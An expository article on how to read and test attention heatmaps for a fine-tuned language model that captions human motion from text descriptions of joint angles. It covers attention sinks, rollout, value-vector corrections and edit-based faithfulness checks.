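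Suppose a model attended equally to every token of this description. If someone added up the weights by body part, [Right Shoulder] would come first with 12 lines and [Right Elbow] second with eight, ahead of several blocks with seven. Zhang and colleagues single out these two blocks in their waving map. They may well have coloured individual tokens, in which case this bias does not arise. But if they added up the weights by block, these two blocks could have turned red without any selective attention.

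Averaging removes this bias, but only a few tokens in a segment may matter, such as "increases" and "117", and the rest of the line dilutes them. Both methods also hide where in the block the attention fell. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues found that vision-language models captioning time-series plots attended mainly to text such as titles and axis labels and only weakly to the plotted line. A motion captioner could similarly attend more to the words "Right Elbow" than to the angles below them. A block with one colour would look the same either way, so it helps to publish the token-level map as well.

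Nguyen and Salim dealt with length by regression instead of division. Their prompts state a false belief and then ask whether the speaker holds it, so the claim X appears twice. At each head, they added up the attention to both copies, and then averaged over all heads and layers. A longer claim has more tokens over which to add up attention, so they fitted this equation for each model:

attention share = a + b × (1 if the answer was wrong, otherwise 0) + c × (length of X in tokens)

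Here b is the difference in attention to the claim between wrongly and correctly answered questions, for claims of the same length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the claim received 7.1% of the attention on wrongly answered questions and 3.8% on correctly answered ones. This is a gap of 3.3 percentage points, and b was 2.9 points. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 0.5 points and b was 0.32. Length therefore accounted for some, but less than half, of the gap in these two models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the one model without a significant difference, the gap was close to zero before and after correcting for length.

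One could run the same regression on motion captions, for instance to test whether the [Right Elbow] block receives more attention when the caption mentions the right arm. But long elbow blocks and captions about arms tend to occur together, because both come from arm movement. The regression would need enough clips that have one without the other, such as a clip of a runner whose elbows bend and straighten while the caption mentions only running.

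### Tokens that attract attention without much content

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention although they carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

A common explanation for heavy attention to the first token is that softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. For example, a head that detects repeated movements may process a description in which nothing repeats. If all 4,000 tokens get a score of 0, each receives a weight of 0.00025, and the head mixes a little of every token into its output. If the first token gets a score of 10 instead, its weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3,999), or about 0.85, which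 leaves 0.15 for all the other tokens. When the first token's value vector is small, the head then adds almost nothing, which may be the best result when no movement repeats.

In at least one model, the attention sink depends on the token's position rather than its content. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, gave a small GPT-2 model 300 texts of 40 tokens each. In the layers they studied, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. When they erased the first token's content but kept its position signal, the figure hardly changed. When they gave the first token the second token's position signal, the figure fell to 1.7%.

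One study of GPT-2 traced the attention sink to three interacting parts of the network, one of which processes the model's learned position vectors. Qwen2.5 encodes position differently, so its sinks must arise in some other way. Removing them requires measuring them in Qwen2.5 itself.

In a captioning prompt, an instruction comes before the motion description, so a map that shows only the description leaves out the first token, which is probably the largest sink. Other sinks may remain. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters (marks that separate parts of a text) among the usual sinks in language models, and motion descriptions are full of them. For example, the name of the right elbow angle and its first segment, "Right Elbow Flexion (bending arm): increases: 20° → 117° [0.0s–1.1s]", contain six words, four numbers, a dozen marks and symbols, and a line break.

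Delimiters can also bias the map towards joints that move. A segment about movement has a colon, an arrow and a pair of square brackets, while a line such as "static at 2° throughout" has none of these. If brackets and colons act as sinks in the tuned model, lines about movement will receive attention that has little to do with what they describe. Nobody seems to have measured this for motion descriptions, though it would be easy to compare the average weight of a bracket with that of a number in the same line.

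Sinks are hard to find automatically. One rule that Su and colleagues describe flags any token whose total attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. In a text of 4,000 tokens, a token would need more than a quarter of all attention to qualify, so the rule could never flag more than three. In the short descriptions of about 1,000 tokens, it could hardly flag any. The rule would miss a delimiter with 20 times the average weight, which would still show up as bright red. Su and colleagues also point out that a sink must contribute little as well as receive high attention, and the weights cannot show how much a token contributes.

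Removing sinks changes the colours a lot. Suppose one token, the sink, has a weight of 0.8 and the next highest has 0.004. If red stands for the highest weight, the second token is at 0.5% of the scale and looks yellow like the remaining tokens. Deleting the sink and rescaling the colours makes the second token the reddest on the page, although nothing in the model has changed.

The order of operations matters too. Take two heads that attend to a sink, an elbow line and a hip line:

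| | Sink | Elbow line | Hip line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Head B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Averaging the heads, then dropping the sink and rescaling, gives the elbow 26% and the hip 74%. Dropping the sink and rescaling within each head before averaging gives both 50%, because it weights head A, with only 2% of its attention on the description, as heavily as head B, with 80%. Averaging first seems the better default, since it keeps the influence of heads with little attention on the description small.

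### Normalising and colouring

Many heatmaps scale their colors from the lowest value in the map to the highest, so even a nearly uniform map shows the full range of colors. If the weights in a 4,000-token description all lay between 0.00024 and 0.00026, the map would still run from pale yellow to deep red. Two maps with separate scales also cannot show that one caption drew more attention to the arms than the other.

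Chen and colleagues avoid this by setting the midpoint of the colour scale at even attention, the level each token would get if attention were spread equally. Tokens above it are red and tokens below it are blue, so a reader can tell whether a colour marks a preference or just the top of a narrow range. The map still needs a colour bar with numbers, because 1.1 and 40 times the even level might otherwise get the same red.

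### Control maps

Even a well-normalised map is hard to judge alone, because a reader doesn't know what it would have looked like if the caption's words had not affected it. Three comparisons help, and all take little compute.

A map of uniform attention should go through the same steps as the real one, including any summing by block. It shows how much of the colour comes from the length of the text, but it cannot reveal a preference for certain positions. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* examined four vision-language models on 1,800 image-question pairs and found that attention gathered disproportionately along the border of the image. Motion descriptions have a fixed layout that ends with the four arm blocks, so a model that favoured the end of the description would favour the arms in every clip, even one of somebody kicking a ball.

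A map from the model before fine-tuning can reveal habits of this kind. LoRA makes this map easy to produce, because switching off the added matrices restores the original Qwen2.5-7B exactly. Both versions should receive the same description and caption so the rows match. If the original model's map has the same red blocks, fine-tuning did not create the pattern, and the pattern cannot explain why the tuned model writes so much better captions. The tuned model may still make better use of what it attends to. If the maps differ, fine-tuning changed the attention, but that alone doesn't show that the change improved the captions.

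The third comparison uses a different output word from the same caption, such as "person" instead of "waves". *Emergent Visual Grounding in Large Multimodal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (2024) makes this comparison by subtracting the average map over all output words from the map for each word, because some background parts of an image attracted attention whatever word the model was writing. This should remove many sinks and position habits without anyone identifying them first. *MVI-Bench* instead divides the map for a question by the map for a generic request to describe the image. This suits questions about motion better than it suits captions, because a captioning prompt is already a generic request.

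Both corrections can mislead. Division exaggerates tiny weights. For example, a token that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003 gets a higher ratio than one that goes from 0.01 to 0.02. Subtraction removes whatever the words have in common, and in a short caption about a wave, "waves", "right" and "hand" might all depend on the right arm. Printing the map for "person" next to the map for "waves" is therefore better than showing only the difference. If the right arm is equally red in both, the model may already have been preparing to write about the wave, or it may attend to those lines whatever it writes, and the map for "waves" can't distinguish between these explanations.

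## What an attention weight leaves out

An attention weight leaves out how much content the model could draw from a token, which words that content originally came from, and what the model did with it afterwards, so even a correctly computed map can mislead.

### How much a token passes on

An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little to the head's output. Suppose a head attends to two tokens in the line "Right Elbow Flexion (bending arm): increases: 20° → 117°" (the numbers are invented) while the model is choosing the word "waves". The token with the larger weight can still add less to the output if its value vector is short enough.

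| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| colon after "(bending arm)" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| "increases" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

On a map, the colon would rank twice as high as "increases", although "increases" contributes five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction that replaces the weight α with

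‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

Here x is the vector of the attended token, Wᵥ and bᵥ turn it into a value vector, Wₒ converts the result back to the width of the model's vectors, and the double bars denote a vector's length. They applied this to BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gave commas, full stops and its separator token large weights, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words, whose lengths typically stayed within about 22% of the average.

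If Qwen2.5 behaves similarly, the correction will matter less for words such as "elbow" than for the colons, arrows and brackets that fill a motion description. It can also handle attention sinks without a threshold for deleting them. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks in several vision-language models took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. The vector lengths have to be measured, because a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

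A head's output also depends on the directions of the weighted value vectors, because they can cancel. Suppose a head attends to the lines about the right elbow. "Increases" has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of (2, 0), "decreases" has a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of (−2, 0), and the other tokens contribute nothing. The two contributions have lengths of 1 and 0.8, but their sum is only (0.2, 0).

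Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account with the score

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

where v is the converted value vector, o is the output, and the cosine is positive if v points the same way as o and negative if it points the opposite way. The scores add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative or greater than 1. In the elbow example they are 5 and −4, which describes the cancellation correctly but would be awkward to colour.

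The paper compares four scores on four language models, including Qwen3-8B, by removing the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens, multiplying them by vector length helped, and adding direction gave the best results throughout. The main comparison did not remove attention sinks, and each token's score was an average over all later positions. A map for the single word "waves" is narrower, so the ranking of the four scores might not carry over exactly.

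A more basic problem with long texts is that different weights can produce the same output. Suppose each value vector contains a single number, 0 for "hip", 1 for "knee" and 2 for "elbow". Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first map would highlight "knee" and the second would highlight "hip" and "elbow", but the rest of the network would receive the same number.

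*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that different sets of attention weights can generally produce the same head output when a text has more tokens than that output has numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a head's output has 128 numbers, and a full motion description has about 4,000 tokens. The weights could therefore shift in at least 3,871 independent directions without changing the output. The map correctly shows the weights the model computed, but later layers receive only the output those weights produce.

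### One position, many words

The word "increases" appears in many lines of many descriptions. To be useful for a caption, its vector has to take in information from earlier tokens about which joint is increasing. After a few layers, the vector at that position represents something closer to "the right elbow bends". When an attention map colours the word, the colour therefore shows the weight on a mixture of information from that word and earlier tokens.

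Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by estimating how strongly the vector at each position responded to small changes in each input word. The word originally at that position accounted for 30.6% of the response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last, so most of the response came from other words. The original word was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a linear transformation could recover 93% of the original words from the last layer.

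They say that summing attention to a position over layers assumes the position keeps its original meaning. Zhang and colleagues combined weights across all layers, so their maps depend on the same assumption. It may cause less error in a map of whole segments than in a map of tokens. In BERT, most of the mixing came from neighbouring words, and if that also holds for motion descriptions, much of the information mixed into the position of "increases" comes from its own line.

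Mixing between blocks is harder to allow for. The left arm's blocks come after the right arm's, and tokens can't draw on later ones. The right elbow's lines therefore can't contain information about the left elbow, but the left elbow's lines can contain information about the whole body. In the waving clip, red on "holds at 24°" might mean that the model used the stillness of the left arm, or that it used information about the right arm carried by those tokens.

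### Rollout on two layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, a method for tracing attention weights in higher layers back to the original words. Rollout can be calculated by hand for a two-layer model and a text of three tokens, "Elbow", "increases" and "person". The model is about to write the next word, so the relevant row of attention weights is the one for the last token, "person".

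Rollout first averages the heads in each layer, which is unnecessary here because each layer has only one. It then accounts for each token keeping its old vector and adding the attention output to it. Rollout treats the two as contributing equally, so it replaces each grid of weights A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the grid in which every token attends only to itself. The weights below are again invented, and each cell lists them in the order "Elbow", "increases", "person".

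| Row | Raw weights | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| "increases", layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| "person", layer 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| "person", layer 2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

The third step multiplies the grids, which means multiplying the weights along each path from a word to the output and adding up the products. "Elbow" can reach the output by passing into "increases" in layer 1 and from there into "person" in layer 2, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It can also pass into "person" in layer 1 and stay there, which gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Its total is 0.19, and the totals for "increases" and "person" are 0.27 and 0.54.

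A map of layer 2 alone would show no weight on "Elbow". Averaging the raw weights of the two layers would give "Elbow" 0.05 and "increases" 0.45. Rollout gives the two words much closer values, because most of the attention to "increases" in layer 2 went to a vector that already contained information from "Elbow".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage nearly vanished in a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where neither method's correlation with a gradient-based score exceeded 0.13.

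Unlike Qwen2.5, neither model read strictly from left to right. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in left-to-right models rollout will favour the first tokens, since every later token can draw on them, and they advise correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on left-to-right models that take images and found large artefacts at the other end, on the last two image patches. In a motion description, a bias towards the start would favour the trajectory.

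Rollout also uses only the weights, so the colon with the short value vector would still outrank "increases". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" to mean influence within the rollout calculation, not exactly how the model's vectors change.

### Content that arrives by another route

Information can also move further from its source than it does in the path through "increases". The header [Right Elbow] comes before the elbow's six segments, so it cannot hold information about them, but the line break after the last segment and the next header, [Left Shoulder], can. If the tuned model collected the elbow's movements in one of these later tokens, the position that produces "waves" could attend to that token instead of the numbers. The map would then show red on a line break or, more misleadingly, on the name of the arm that stayed still.

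It is unclear whether the tuned model does this. Punctuation has short vectors in BERT, so line breaks may not carry much either. Headers may differ because they consist of ordinary words.

There is better evidence that answer options can relay content. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 language models, some from the Qwen2.5 family, a passage followed by a question and four options. Average accuracy was 69.26%. When they stopped the option tokens from attending to the passage, but let the position that produces the answer attend to everything, accuracy fell to 42.46%. This suggests that the answer depended heavily on information the options had taken from the passage. Part of the drop may be due to the disruption itself, because the models scored 54.54% when the passage came last, which also prevented the options from drawing on it.

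Zhang and colleagues use the same order for questions about motion, with the description first, then the question, then the options. The model can therefore move information from the hip and knee lines to the word "Legs" in the options, and from there to the answer position. A map that shows only the answer position's attention to the description would miss this route.

The tuned model does not seem to need the answer options. When Zhang and colleagues removed them at test time and had the model write its own answer, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on BABEL-QA and 7.1 on HuMMan-QA, modest losses for a harder task. These results do not show how much the model uses the options when it has them, so a map for a multiple-choice answer should include the question and options and, ideally, show what the options attended to.

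### When the question comes last

In a left-to-right model, tokens can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vectors of a description that comes before the question cannot depend on the question. If someone asks "Which body part does the person use?" in one prompt and "Which direction does the person move?" in another, after the same description, every token in the description has the same vector in every layer and the same attention to earlier tokens in both prompts. The model therefore has to encode the description in a way that works for any question that might follow.

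Only the attention weights of the question and everything after it can show how the model responded to a particular question. Weights within the description are identical for all questions about the same clip, so they can look sensible without reflecting what was asked. Rollout mixes the two kinds of weight by multiplying them together. A simple check is to print the maps for two questions about the same clip side by side. If the arms are equally red for a question about arms and a question about legs, the colour has little to do with the question.

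This problem does not arise in captioning, where a fixed instruction comes before the description, so the description's vectors can be specific to captioning from the start. Zhang and colleagues also trained separate LoRA adapters for the two tasks. The same description therefore gets different vectors in each, and a caption map does not show how the other model processes a clip.

If the question and options came first, the description's vectors could depend on them, but the options could no longer draw on the description. Ok and Lee's models lost 14.72 points with this order. Models that attend in both directions lost almost nothing, which supports Ok and Lee's view that left-to-right attention causes the loss. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points.

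For motion, one could put the question both before and after the description and leave the options at the end. The weights within the description could then reflect the question. However, the adapter would need retraining for the new format, and the results on reading passages don't show whether accuracy would improve.

### What happens outside attention

Each layer adds the attention output to the vector that the token already had. That older vector bypasses the attention step along the residual path, and attention weights don't measure its contribution. For example, the position that produces "hand" in the waving caption already holds "right", and after "waves with his right" a language model can predict "hand" with little help from an elbow angle. The head still has to spread its weights across the available tokens, so a map for "hand" will show some colour on the description even if the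 model predicted the word almost entirely from the caption so far.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of each update comes from other tokens. Based on attention weights alone, the share in BERT was 97.1%. When they compared the lengths of the actual vectors, and included the residual path and the rescaling step that follows it, the share was 18.8% in BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a related model.

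Rollout's equal shares are therefore far off for these models. If attention supplied a fifth of each update in the three-token example instead of half, the scores would fall from 0.19 to 0.04 for "Elbow" and from 0.27 to 0.15 for "increases". The right proportion may be different for Qwen2.5, because it rescales its vectors at a different point in the layer.

After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a feed-forward network, which holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT and GPT-2. The network handles each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other tokens. But the vector it receives already mixes information from several tokens, and the network can strengthen one token's contribution and suppress another's. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and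 colleagues, 2023) compared length-corrected maps from before and after this step. On a scale where 0 means that the ranking of the cells stayed the same, the average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The paper also found that the residual path and rescaling tend to cancel part of the feed-forward network's effect. In these fairly small models, the feed-forward step changed the map modestly in most layers and more in a few.

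The feed-forward layer matters for motion mainly because it can combine details. Suppose one number in a vector measures how far the arm is raised, another measures how much the forearm swings, and both run from 0 to 1. A feed-forward unit that computes max(0, raised + swinging − 1) gives 0.6 when both are 0.8 and 0 when either is missing, so it detects something like a wave. The attention weights that delivered the two numbers would be the same without this unit, so the map cannot show whether the model combined the details.

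The weights also cannot show why the model chose one word over another. The probabilities of "right" and "left" in the caption come from the same position and the same attention weights, so both words have the same map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation for rollout, which gives the same map whichever answer the model favours. Finding out how the model chose the side of the wave requires another method.

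### Reading two intervals or comparing them

Calling such a map a "reasoning trace" implies that the model did more than read the relevant lines. For example, the answer to the sample question about the body part used between a lunge and a reverse lunge is "Legs". To work this out from the description, a person would have to recognise two patterns of hip and knee angles as the two lunges, since the description never names them, then note when the first ends and the second begins, and look for movement between those times.

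Suppose a lunge lasts from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds, a knee bend from 2.4 to 3.2 seconds, and a reverse lunge from 3.5 to 4.8 seconds. The bend falls between the two lunges because 2.4 is later than 2.2 and 3.2 is earlier than 3.5. A map for "Legs" might show red on all three intervals. That would be good evidence that the model attended to them, but not that it compared their times. A weighted average does not preserve the order of its inputs. With equal weights, the average of 2.2 and 3.5 is 2.85 whichever comes first.

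The model could still make the comparison elsewhere, for instance in a feed-forward network. A head could also make part of the comparison if its queries matched the keys of segments within a certain time range. But the weights would look the same if the head attended to those segments because they mention a knee.

The model might also guess "Legs" from the names of the exercises, without any comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained a version on descriptions that included the trajectory but no joint angles. It still answered 56.2% of the BABEL-QA questions and 67.4% of the HuMMan-QA questions correctly, compared with 66.7% and 90.1% for the version with all 26 angles. A model can evidently answer many questions about exercises and body parts without joint angles, though it isn't purely guessing, since a lunge moves the pelvis and the trajectory records when.

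The prompt ends with "Answer with the correct option text only", so the model writes no intermediate steps. It must make any comparison of times inside the network before it outputs "Legs", which leaves no sentence such as "the lunge ends at 2.2 seconds" to check against the description. Written steps would also give the model new positions that can draw on the description, the question and the options together. When Ok and Lee asked for such steps, the accuracy gap between their two prompt orders shrank from 14.72 points to 7.47.

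Written steps can also be unfaithful, but they contain specific claims, whereas an attention map with both lunges marked in red doesn't show which lunge came first.

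## Testing the map by editing the description

Anyone who can read a motion description can edit it, run the model again and see whether the caption changes. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and trained adapters, and their project page links to 17 variants of the descriptions, so others could easily run such tests.

### Five edits to a wave

The table lists five simple edits to the waving clip's description. Nobody appears to have tried them on the tuned model, so the right-hand column contains predictions, not results. The predictions assume that the published map is faithful, meaning that the caption depended on the right-arm blocks.

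| Edit | Prediction if the map is faithful |
|---|---|
| Delete the [Right Shoulder] and [Right Elbow] blocks | "Waves" and "right" become much less likely |
| Replace the segments in both blocks with "static" lines | The caption describes someone standing still |
| Exchange left and right throughout | The person waves with the left hand |
| Change the right ankle from −14° to −12° | The caption stays the same |
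| Start the wave one second later | The caption stays the same |

The first edit, deletion, leaves the right arm unmentioned, while the second states that it stayed still. The second edit can use values from the left arm, whose elbow "holds at 24°". The description then contains no movement, so a caption that still mentioned waving would be strong evidence against the map.

Swapping left and right gives the most specific prediction. Many kinds of damage to the description could stop a model from writing "waves", but few would make it write "left". However, the swap changes both arms at once, so if the caption switches sides, the model may have used the description of either the moving arm or the still one. Only a separate edit to the left arm can help to tell which.

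The ankle edit is a control, and it works only if the change is small. If the ankle line became "repeats 5 cycles (-30° to 20°)", a good captioner should mention the foot, even if the still ankle had received little attention. A pale colour suggests that the model made little use of the original line, but a different line could still affect the caption.

Changing one number is also a much smaller edit than deleting about 20 lines. Deleting all the blocks for both legs, which take up 26 lines in this clip, would be a better control for the first edit. If the caption stays the same after that deletion but changes when the right arm is deleted, the amount of missing text is probably not the reason for the change.

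The timing edit takes more work than the others. The arm moves from 0.0 to 4.0 seconds in a 4.1-second clip, so starting the movement later requires a longer clip. The header has to change to 5.1 seconds and 102 frames, each right-arm angle needs an opening "holds" segment, and every other interval that ends at 4.1 seconds needs a new end time. The caption contains no times, so it should stay the same. Moving a jump to the end of the clip should change the answer to a question such as "What action does the person do after they jump?" A map that gives each line a single colour can't be used to predict this effect, because it does not separate the angles from the times.

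The caption itself is a coarse measure of these effects. Suppose that after "a person waves with his", the model gives "right" a probability of 0.96 and "left" 0.03, and that an edit changes these to 0.60 and 0.35 (the numbers are invented). The model still writes "right", but the odds have fallen from 32 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. It is therefore worth recording

log(p(right) / p(left))

before and after each edit, with the same caption words leading up to it. In this example the value drops from 3.5 to 0.5, a large effect that the caption would have hidden.

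### How edits go wrong

Every full description in the training data covered all 26 angles, so the model was never tuned on one without a right arm. If deleting the arm changes the caption, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar text. Blocking attention to the lines about the arm would leave the text intact, though that has its own problems. In the short version, which lists only the three most active angles, a missing arm is normal, but it implies that other joints moved more.

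"Static" lines avoid the gap, and the model must have seen many still arms in training, but these lines can contradict the ones around them. Suppose someone changes only the elbow line of the waving clip, to "static at 5°", and leaves "Right Shoulder Rotation: repeats 5 cycles (-25° to 17°)" as it is. The rules measure that rotation by how the forearm swings around the line of the upper arm. With the elbow bent to 117°, the wrist of a 25 cm forearm is about 22 cm from that line, and a 42° swing moves it about 16 cm. With the elbow at 5°, the same swing moves the wrist less than 2 cm, so the wave almost disappears even though the edited text still lists five cycles.

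Editing the leg lines causes a similar problem. If someone replaces the hip and knee cycles of a walking clip with "static" lines and leaves the trajectory alone, the text describes a person gliding across the room with stiff legs. The model's response to that text is weak evidence of how it handles walking.

Find-and-replace can't correctly exchange left and right, because some numbers must also change sign. In a clip of a left-leg kick, the trajectory block has the segment "turns right 8° → -67°". Left turns count as positive, so the mirror image is "turns left -8° → 67°". Find-and-replace would produce "turns left 8° → -67°", where the word doesn't match the numbers. Sideways position needs the same sign change, as do the angles for tilting, bending or twisting the trunk and tilting the head. Find-and-replace would skip these because their names don't contain "left" or "right". It would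 also put the left arm's blocks before the right arm's, an order that the rules never produce.

Most of these errors disappear if researchers edit the recording and then use the rules to generate a new description. Mirroring a clip means reversing the sideways coordinate of every joint, swapping the names of the left and right joints, and running the conversion again. Stopping the wave means holding the right elbow and wrist in place relative to the trunk. The new text will have the usual format and consistent numbers, but it may still describe a movement nobody would make, such as the stiff-legged glide.

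Changing the recording can affect more lines of the text than intended. The rules measure the twist of the lower back partly from the position of the right shoulder, so moving that joint can alter the [Lumbar Spine] block. Comparing the old and new texts line by line takes seconds and would show any unintended changes.

### What happened when researchers moved the joints

Researchers had met many of these problems before anyone converted motion into text for this purpose. They were testing maps that colour a skeleton's joints by their importance to a classifier. The obvious test was to mask the important joints, but masking can produce an impossible body. For example, setting a hand's coordinates to zero moves the hand to the origin of the coordinate system.

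To keep the changes realistic, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, shifted selected joints by 2.5 cm in random directions, which is within the 1 to 7 cm error of the Kinect camera that made the recordings. They ranked the joints by their importance to EfficientGCN, a network that recognises actions from skeletons, using two standard methods, CAM and Grad-CAM. They also ranked the joints at random for comparison. If the methods work, shifting their top-ranked joints should change the predicted probability more than shifting randomly chosen ones.

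The methods' rankings mostly did not beat a random ranking. For "writing", the action the classifier recognized least accurately, the random ranking did better at every distance up to 40 cm and worse only at 80 cm. For "jump up", which the classifier got wrong once in 276 clips, the rankings did equally well at the smallest shifts, and the methods did better only at large shifts that badly distorted the skeleton. Pellano and colleagues concluded that changes in the prediction were an unreliable test of explanations for this model, because its probabilities hardly changed.

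The way they shifted the joints may be part of the reason. They shifted each joint by the same amount in every frame, so its velocity, one of EfficientGCN's three kinds of input, stayed the same. The shifts also changed bone lengths, so the paper's description of them as "biomechanically correct" seems generous even at 2.5 cm.

They had more confidence in stability, which measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. CAM and Grad-CAM were clearly more stable than random colours. But stability is a weak requirement. A map that coloured the right arm red in every clip would be perfectly stable but wrong for clips of people waving with their left arm.

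Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, questioned this way of shifting joints. They left the skeleton unchanged and altered the weights that a classifier had learned for particular body points. They ranked the points with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other inputs. One of their classifiers normally detected 94.4% of cerebral palsy cases in recordings of infants. Suppressing the ten highest-ranked points cut this to 37.2%, while suppressing ten random points cut it to 61.2%.

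The results for everyday actions were less clear. This table shows the classifier's accuracy on "pick up" after Tempel and colleagues weakened different numbers of points.

| Points weakened | Ranked by SHAP | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| 7 | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| 10 | 54.4% | 29.4% |

Up to about six points, those chosen by the ranking were more important than those chosen at random, but beyond that, random choices did more damage. The paper puts the two at almost the same level by ten points, which overstates how well the ranking did for "pick up". The ranking may fall behind because its top points include several from the same hand, which carry much the same information, while random points are spread over the body.

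An edit to a motion description should be large enough to change what the person is doing. Moving a wrist by 2.5 cm turns a 25 cm forearm by 6° at most, so a person who was waving is still waving. Holding the arm still or mirroring the wave gives a different movement that a human body can also perform.

### When either of two lines is enough

If someone deletes a red line and the caption stays the same, the map is not necessarily wrong, because the model may have used the same information from elsewhere.

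The full description of someone walking in place includes the lack of travel at least twice. A summary line near the top gives the total displacement, and a segment further down gives the forward position as static. Suppose one model writes "in place" if it finds either line, while a second recognises a wave only if it finds both a raised arm and a swinging forearm. In the table, 1 means that the model writes the phrase and 0 means that it doesn't.

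| Lines left in the text | Either line is enough | Both lines are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first description, deleting either line alone has no effect, so each line seems useless, but deleting both removes the phrase. In the second, deleting either line removes the phrase, so each seems responsible for the whole result. Single deletions therefore underestimate the effect of lines that can replace each other and double-count the effect of lines that work only together.

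A red summary line could therefore correctly mark what the model used, even if deleting the line changes nothing. The model may have used the summary line while it was there and the position segment only after the deletion. It may also have used the position segment from the start, and the attention weights from the unedited text can't show which happened.

Deleting blocks of the description in pairs would expose many such cases and take little computing time. A full description has 14 blocks, one for the trajectory and 13 for parts of the body, which makes 91 pairs. At the 1.15 seconds per caption that Zhang and colleagues measured on one H200 graphics processor, testing all 91 pairs for one clip would take less than two minutes. Testing all 16,384 combinations of blocks would take a little over five hours. Unfamiliar text is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since most of those combinations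 describe very incomplete bodies.

Another option is to make the two lines contradict each other, for example by giving a displacement of 3 metres in the summary while leaving the forward position static. The result can show which line the model favours when both are present, but it needs some caution because the rules would never produce such a text.

### What the published ablations can settle

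Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the description, but for every clip at once and to study accuracy. The table below gives their results with Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The last column is the share of captions correctly matched to their own motion from a pool of 32.

| Description | BABEL-QA | HuMMan-QA | Captions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and all 26 angles | 66.7 | 90.1 | 58.4 |
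| All 26 angles, no trajectory | 64.9 | 90.1 | 57.4 |
| Trajectory only | 56.2 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Trajectory and three angles | 73.3 | 91.0 | 54.7 |

Leaving out the trajectory makes little difference in any column, yet the published map for "walking in place" shows red on the trajectory. It would be premature to conclude that the map highlights something the model doesn't need, partly because the differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

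If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 66.7% score on the 393 test questions of BABEL-QA is 2.4 percentage points. For the difference between two such independent scores it is 3.4 points, so a drop of 1.8 points is unremarkable. These standard errors are a little too low. *Motion Question Answering via Modular Motion Programs* (Endo, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced BABEL-QA, drew the 393 questions from only 171 motions. If a model tends to get all the questions about a clip right or all of them wrong, the test contains less information than 393 independent questions would. In the extreme case, the standard error of one score would be about 3.6 points.

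However, both versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise. The version without trajectory got seven fewer answers right. If it lost seven correct answers and gained none, a split that uneven would occur by chance only 1 time in 64. If it lost 40 and gained 33, the drop would mean very little. Zhang and colleagues give only the totals.

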